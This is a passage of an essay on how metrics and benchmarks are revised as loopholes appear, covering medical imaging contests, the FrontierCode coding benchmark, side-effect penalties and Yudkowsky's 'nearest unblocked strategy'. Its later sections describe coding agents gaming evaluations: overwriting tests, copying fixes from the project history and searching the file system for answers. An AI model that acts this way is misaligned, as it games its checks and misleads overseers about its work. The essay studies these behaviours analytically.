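Gilbert's ratio, the lesion-by-lesion Dice score and the penalty for wrong answers come from different fields, but people arrived at them in much the same way. Written out as a procedure, the revision cycle looks like this:

1. State the goal in words, such as "find every metastasis without burying the radiologist in false marks".
2. Propose a metric.
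3. Run trivial baselines through it.
4. Look for a loophole, which may turn up as a baseline that scores too well, an odd result, or a trick that a competitor publishes.
5. Change the rule.
6. Rerun the old systems and the old baselines under the new rule.
7. Publish a numbered new version, and go back to step 3.

Rerunning old baselines matters because revising a metric can reopen a loophole that somebody closed long ago. The extreme dependency score of 2008 reopened one, and testing it once on a forecaster who always issues a warning would have shown the problem.

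Revising a metric also creates problems. Scores from before a change are not comparable with scores from after it. The same tumour outline can score far lower under the 2023 BraTS rules than under the earlier ones, and a reader who saw only the two numbers might think the software had got much worse. New rules also create new edge cases, as the BraTS minimum lesion sizes did, and special cases pile up until few people can apply them correctly. In the ISLES stroke contest, the organisers' own software applied a rule to the wrong score, and a participant noticed the error.

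### Metrics Reloaded

*Metrics Reloaded*, a set of recommendations by Maier-Hein and colleagues, is meant to replace some of this case-by-case repair with general rules for medical imaging. In the companion paper, *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2024) show why researchers wanted such rules. They counted 97 different metrics in about 15 years of biomedical imaging competitions. They also asked the organisers of 138 competitions held between 2018 and 2022 why they had chosen their metrics. In 24% of the competitions, the reason was common practice. A metric's weaknesses were also hard to look up, because a typical search for its name plus a word such as "pitfall" returned about 22,000 results.

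The consortium used a Delphi process, in which organisers send experts a questionnaire, summarise the answers, and send the summary back for another round, until the group agrees or the remaining disagreements are clear. It also collected pitfalls from the wider research community through social media. The companion paper has 76 authors, including Fabian Isensee, whose team won BraTS in 2020 with the step that deleted small tumours. People who have exploited a metric are useful members of such a group. But a Delphi process only establishes what experts agree on, and they could all overlook the same loophole.

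The consortium sorts pitfalls into three classes:

- **The wrong kind of task.** A team scores voxels when doctors need to know about lesions, so a large tumour hides several missed small ones.
- **The wrong metric for the task.** A team uses accuracy for a rare disease, or the Dice score for structures only a few voxels wide.
- **A suitable metric, badly applied.** A team averages scores carelessly, handles missing values badly, or reports a mean without its uncertainty.

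The classes are useful because they need different repairs. The BraTS exploit of 2020, for example, required a better rule for blank scans, but not necessarily a new formula.

To choose a metric, a team first fills in a "problem fingerprint", a structured description of what the clinic needs, what the target looks like, what the test data contain, and what the software produces. Decision trees then lead from these answers to a short list of metrics. For software that outlines brain metastases before radiotherapy, the main entries might look like this:

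| Property | Answer | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| What the clinic needs | Every metastasis, outlined separately | Score each lesion, not the pooled voxels |
| Cost of errors | A miss is worse than a false mark | Give sensitivity more weight than precision |
| Size of the target | From a few voxels to thousands | Use a lenient rule for matching tiny lesions |
| Importance of the edge | High, because healthy brain lies next to it | Add a measure of distance between boundaries |
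| Quality of the reference standard | Experts differ slightly at the edges | Ignore boundary errors below a set tolerance |
| Empty scans | Possible at follow-up | Fix the rule for them before the test |

The team ends up with at least three numbers: a detection score, an average Dice score for the lesions found, and a boundary score. For detection it could use F2, a relative of F1 that gives a miss four times the weight of a false mark:

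F2 = 5 × hits / (5 × hits + 4 × misses + false marks)

Suppose a set of scans contains ten metastases. System A finds nine and makes six false marks, while system B finds six and makes none. B scores slightly higher on F1 (0.75 against 0.72), but A scores clearly higher on F2 (0.82 against 0.65).

Each of the three numbers can still be misleading on its own. A system can raise its average Dice score for the lesions it finds by leaving difficult ones unmarked, though this would lower its detection score. The team must decide that a miss is four times as bad as a false mark, and the fingerprint requires the team to record that choice so that a doctor who disagrees can object.

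### Whether researchers follow the advice

Better advice has not yet consistently improved practice. In *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025) ran another Delphi process with 92 experts, this time on software that analyses videos of operations. They sorted validation pitfalls into problems with data, choice of metric, and how researchers combine and report results. Their systematic review of surgical AI papers found these pitfalls widespread. Some of the papers probably predate the advice, so the review is better evidence of the state of the field than of whether anyone ignored *Metrics Reloaded*.

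The framework was designed for images, and applying it to surgical video also exposed a gap. Suppose two programs label each of 100 video frames with the stage of the operation. One flickers, mislabelling ten scattered frames, while the other is steady but recognises a new stage 15 frames late. The flickering program has the higher accuracy (90% against 85%), although a surgeon may well find the steady one easier to use. Averaging over frames can also mislead. In one example, the outlines of surgical instruments were much worse during the two most important stages of the procedure than the mean Dice score suggested.

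Reinke and colleagues also describe a failure that changing the metric's formula would not have prevented. Developers had used detection scores to validate software that spots polyps during colonoscopy, and those scores improved. A randomised trial in community practice then found that detection of clinically relevant growths (adenomas) did not improve, while irrelevant findings and procedure times increased.

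*Metric Hub* (Becker, Oppelt and colleagues, 2026) applies the same format to the quality of the data used to train and test medical AI. Each of its 60 metrics has a "card" that lists its definition, uses and pitfalls, modelled on the cards from *Metrics Reloaded*. Becker and colleagues advise against calculating all 60, so they built 14 decision trees for choosing among them, but a small team that followed both frameworks would still have a lot to read before it tested anything.

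They also caution against judging a revision by whether scores rise, because adding rare cases and a wider mix of patients can lower a system's average performance while making the system more useful in practice.

### Two versions of FrontierCode

Many coding benchmarks only check whether an agent's code passes a set of tests, which leaves a loophole for code that works but that no careful programmer would accept. *Introducing FrontierCode*, from the AI company Cognition, describes a 2026 benchmark that tests whether a project's maintainers would merge the code. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks and grading criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are "blocking", and a solution that fails any of them scores zero.

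Version 1.1 dealt with agents that look up the answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that agents may use the internet, but that a run scores zero if Cognition's checks flag it for consulting a source that contains the solution. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* announces a similar rule for another agent benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0.

Giving a detected lookup a score of zero removes its gain, but this is a weak deterrent because an agent that is stuck will score zero anyway. If the checks catch 90% of lookups and a copied solution would otherwise score 60%, looking up the answer scores 6% on average, compared with zero for giving up honestly. To remove the incentive, the penalty has to be worse than the result of a failed attempt. Terminal-Bench does this for what it classes as cheating, as opposed to reward hacking, by taking down the entire submission.

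Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a larger revision, released in October. Compared with version 1.1, tasks come from 55% more projects and have 43% more blocking criteria, and the reference solutions change 89% more lines of code. New "thoroughness" criteria cover things an agent should work out for itself. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of a program and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, the agent has to fix both. This closes a loophole for agents that do only what the request literally describes.

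Cognition published scores for eight models on both versions. The ranks below compare only these eight.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Rank | Version 2.0 | Rank | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 1 | 45.5% | 1 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 2 | 42.8% | 2 | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 3 | 23.9% | 6 | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 4 | 28.6% | 3 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 5 | 26.3% | 4 | 21.2 |
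| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 6 | 24.3% | 5 | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 7 | 17.7% | 8 | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 8 | 19.3% | 7 | 24.6 |

Old scores can't be converted into new ones with a simple adjustment, because the drops range from 9 to 27 points. The models' order is much more stable. Of the 28 pairs of models, 24 keep the same order, and three of the four reversals involve SWE-2. Readers can make these comparisons only because the old and new versions overlap.

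Cognition changed the projects, the size of the tasks and the criteria at the same time, so the table can't show why the scores fell. SWE-2's drop could reflect harder work, stricter grading or both. Regrading the old solutions under the new criteria would separate the two effects.

The reference solutions also needed repair. In version 2.0, they differ from the change the project originally accepted in 80% of tasks, up from 60% in version 1.0. During one automated audit, an agent found a security flaw in a project's own code.

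A revised benchmark may not stay useful for long. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to fix faulty tasks in an earlier coding benchmark, and it became a standard measure of progress. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called it "increasingly contaminated", meaning that its tasks had leaked into training data, and recommended another benchmark.

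### Penalties for side effects

Researchers in AI safety have gone through a similar cycle with a metric that exists mostly in theory. A robot that earns reward for fetching a parcel may knock over a vase on the way, because the reward doesn't mention vases. Nobody can list everything the robot should leave alone, so researchers proposed a general penalty for changing the world:

total reward = task reward − β × difference from a baseline

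The number β sets the strength of the penalty. In the simplest version, the baseline is the state of the world when the robot started.

This penalty can favor doing nothing. If fetching the parcel earns 1 point and unavoidably changes the world by 0.2, the robot scores highest by standing still whenever β is above 5. Lowering β below 5 makes fetching the parcel worthwhile, but the penalty may then be too small to stop the robot from breaking the vase.

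The plain penalty can also reward a robot for blocking other people's changes. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the dish, the world can't return to its starting state, so the robot can reduce its penalty by taking the dish away first.

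One obvious repair is to compare the world with how it would be if the robot had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the robot has no reason to interfere. But this baseline can reward the robot for undoing its own good work. In another simulation, a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt, and the robot earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase would have broken if the robot had never acted, so the robot can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to bring the world closer to the baseline.

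Krakovna and colleagues changed both the baseline and how the difference from it is measured. Their "stepwise" baseline is the situation that would result if the robot paused now instead of taking its next action. Once the vase is safe, pausing leaves it safe, so putting it back no longer reduces the penalty. To catch delayed effects, the method also compares how the two situations would develop if the robot then stayed idle.

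"Relative reachability" measures which future situations the robot has put out of reach:

penalty = average over all states *x* of max(0, R(baseline, *x*) − R(current, *x*))

R measures how easily the robot can get from one state to another, on a scale from 0 to 1. It falls as the journey gets longer, and is 0 if the robot can't get there.

For example, a room with two vases, each either intact or broken, has four possible states if we ignore the robot's position and journey length. The robot can reach all four while both vases are intact. After it breaks one vase, it can reach only two, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. After it breaks both, it can reach only one, and the penalty is 0.75. A simpler measure depends only on whether the robot can still return to the baseline. It gives the maximum penalty for the first broken vase, so the penalty gives the robot no reason to spare the second.

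Relative reachability also weakens the incentive to do nothing, because changes that the robot can easily reverse, such as moving a chair, incur only a small penalty. But a robot that does nothing incurs no penalty, so idleness is still the best policy if the penalty weight β is large enough.

The stepwise baseline also has a drawback. Suppose the robot opens the front door to go shopping, and wind through the open door will eventually knock over a vase. The table shows what each baseline encourages the robot to do.

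| Baseline | Customer about to eat | Rescued vase | Door left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting state | Take the sushi away | Leave it safe | Close the door |
| Never having acted | Leave the customer alone | Put it back on the belt | Close the door |
| Pausing for this step | Leave the customer alone | Leave it safe | No reason to close it |

The robot is penalized for opening the door, but the open door then becomes part of the baseline, so closing it brings no reward. The repair removed the robot's incentive to undo good results, but also its incentive to undo harm. To remove only the first, the penalty would have to depend on which results people want, and it was designed to work without that information.

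Later work made such penalties more practical. Averaging over every possible state is feasible in a small simulated room but not in a real one. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, instead penalised changes in an agent's ability to pursue a randomly generated goal, which avoided many side effects in a much larger simulated world. Krakovna and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, rewarded agents for staying able to do other tasks later. They proved that one version gives an agent no incentive to interfere with others if nothing in the world happens by chance.

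### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave a general reason to expect trouble with such repairs. If designers forbid a bad strategy that scores well, a system that searches for high scores will move to the highest-scoring strategy still allowed. This new strategy, which he called the "nearest unblocked strategy", is often similar to the forbidden one.

Consider an invented coding agent with five strategies:

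| Strategy | Score | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite the tests | 100 | 0 |
| Copy the fix from the project's history | 98 | 0 |
| Copy the fix from another folder | 96 | 0 |
| Write code that handles only the tested cases | 90 | 10 |
| Solve the problem | 60 | 60 |

Protecting the tests lowers the score from 100 to 98 but does not benefit the user. The value to the user rises to only 10 after three repairs, then to 60 after the fourth. Designers who looked only at the first few repairs might reasonably conclude that they were making no progress.

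Real agents move from one strategy to the next in this way. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models hard problems in an environment with no answer to find. Nearly every model looked for one anyway, and the searches escalated from the project's history to its underlying storage and then to the rest of the file system.

Those searches couldn't succeed, however, which points to a weakness in the argument. Designers can block several strategies with one repair. Removing every copy of the answer from the machine, for example, blocks the strategies in both the second and third rows of the table. If the agent could score 97 by solving the problem, designers would need only two repairs instead of four, which fits Gui's finding that the attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems. The argument is strongest where bad strategies are numerous, score better than honest work, and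 have too little in common for one rule to cover them.

### 233 planted failures

Medical image generators, which produce artificial scans that researchers can use to enlarge training sets, provide a test of how much a set of metrics can miss. In *The limits of reconstruction fidelity and evaluation in medical image synthesis*, Seyfarth, Frisch and colleagues (2026) introduced known faults into real lung CT scans and chest X-rays, each at four strengths. They changed the brightness, degraded the images, deformed organs, reduced the variety of cases, and inserted copies of other patients' scans.

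A fault counted as detected only if the metric changed in the expected direction, the change was statistically clear, and it exceeded the normal variation between sets of unaltered images. Across 233 settings, no metric detected every fault. Many of the metrics compare images using features extracted by a pretrained neural network. Swapping that network changed whether a metric detected a fault, or how severe the fault had to be, in 37.6% of the CT comparisons and 60.8% of the X-ray comparisons.

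The concern here is that a generator could copy its training scans, which would produce very realistic images but no new cases. None of the general metrics reliably detected copies, but a detector built for this purpose found exact ones.

The Fréchet inception distance (FID), the most widely used metric in this field, may even favour generators that copy. It measures how far the features of generated images are, as a group, from those of real ones. Seyfarth and colleagues compared the CT system with the best FID against the one whose first stage reproduced real scans most accurately. The copy detector flagged 625 images from the system with the best FID and 374 from the other. For X-rays, the figures were 672 and 369. Both systems with the best FID also compressed images more heavily, so the comparison doesn't prove that a better FID causes copying.

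Combining metrics helped greatly in some cases. When the researchers removed part of the variety from the CT scans, FID alone predicted the severity of the fault worse than a constant guess (an R² of −0.10, where 1 is perfect). Adding a metric for the spread of the images raised R² to 0.73. For changes in brightness, adding a measure of lung density raised R² from 0.12 to 0.90. The researchers chose these examples after seeing the results, so the typical benefit is probably smaller.

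The study is good evidence against relying on one metric, but much weaker evidence that revision can never finish, because adding the copy detector closed one of the gaps the study found. However, the researchers chose every fault themselves, so none of the 233 settings involved a system that had trained against the metrics and found a fault nobody had thought of.

### The case for repair

Some loopholes stay closed. A detector that ignores its input can only flag cases at a fixed rate, and the Peirce score gives any such detector zero on average, whatever the rate. The score has needed no further revision against these detectors since 1884. Its later problems concerned how it weighs misses and false alarms.

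Fixed reports, blank outlines, universal refusals and idle agents are almost as easy to test, because each takes only a few minutes to write. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist relies partly on this principle. Shortcuts that use the input, such as relying on a chest drain in an X-ray, are harder to list in advance.

Moritz Hardt makes a different case, based on what benchmarks have achieved, in his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*. He accepts the usual criticisms, including that benchmarks encourage gaming, but points out that rankings have been far more reliable than scores. Models that do better on ImageNet, a famous collection of labelled photographs, also tend to do better on other image collections, even though their accuracy changes. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era models on a deliberately different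 collection of noisy web images, the models ranked in the same order. A loophole that raises every model's score by a similar amount therefore matters little to someone who only wants to pick the best one.

Hardt doesn't think this record carries over to language models. Their developers choose their own training data, so a weaker model may outscore a stronger one because its training prepared it better for the test. When many tests are combined into one ranking, adding a weak model can also change the order of the leading ones. According to Quanta Magazine, he believes benchmarks are "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

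*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) proposes a fix for unequal preparation, a problem it analyses as a game. Each developer's payoff is a reward for its model's rank minus the cost of any extra training aimed at the benchmark. Suppose model A would score 70 and model B 69 without such training, each extra point costs 1 unit, and first place is worth 10. B's developer can spend slightly more than 1 unit to take first place. A's developer then spends a little to take it back, and the contest escalates until B's developer gives up. A's developer can then save money by stopping too, but that makes it worthwhile for B's developer to start again, so no pair of choices is stable. Chen and colleagues prove that current benchmarks generally create games like this one.

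The proposed remedy is to train every model on the same small set of task-specific examples before the test. Extra training usually brings smaller and smaller gains, so gaining another point might then take 20 units of effort instead of 1. Neither developer would find that worthwhile, so A would stay ahead. In one case study, after 3,000 steps of common training, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 further steps to change the ranking.

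Training every model on the benchmark's task before testing it could work well against last-minute preparation, but it assumes that the benchmark measures the right thing. If organisers trained every tumour-outlining system on the BraTS 2020 score, all the systems might learn to delete small tumours from their outlines. The ranking would still be fair, but patients would be no better off. Organisers also need to be able to train the models they test, which a company may not allow.

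A less encouraging result from Hardt's department concerns "dynamic" benchmarks, in which people keep collecting new data in response to the latest model and developers train the next model on it. The theoretical study, summarised by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, proves that in a simple version of this process, performance improves at first but can stall after only three rounds. This result is about models rather than metrics, but it suggests that repeating a cycle doesn't guarantee progress.

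### How much searching each side assumes

The two sides differ mainly over how many strategies a system will try. If an evaluation has five independent checks and each catches 80% of useless behaviours, about 0.03% (0.2⁵) of those behaviours will pass all five.

| Candidates tried | Useless ones expected to pass all five checks |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 3 |
| 10 million | 3,200 |

A hospital that compares three products is very unlikely to find a useless one that passes evaluation, even if all three are useless. A training run that tries millions of variations could produce thousands that are useless but pass. Using ten checks would reduce those thousands to about one, but only if the checks fail independently, which they often don't when they share a reference standard or a language-model judge.

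People who expect metrics to stabilize must assume that selection on the metric stays fairly weak, or that designers can add independent checks faster than systems learn to pass them. They must also assume that honest work eventually scores better than exploiting the remaining loopholes. These assumptions are plausible for a mammography product with a fixed threshold.

People who expect metrics to need endless repairs have to assume that the search for strategies is wide, that useless strategies that score well remain within its reach, and that training favours them over honest work. Goodhart's law alone doesn't establish any of these assumptions. They are more plausible for a capable agent with access to files and the internet, especially on problems it can't otherwise solve. Even then, an unchanged rule can hold for years against one generation of agents and fail against the next.
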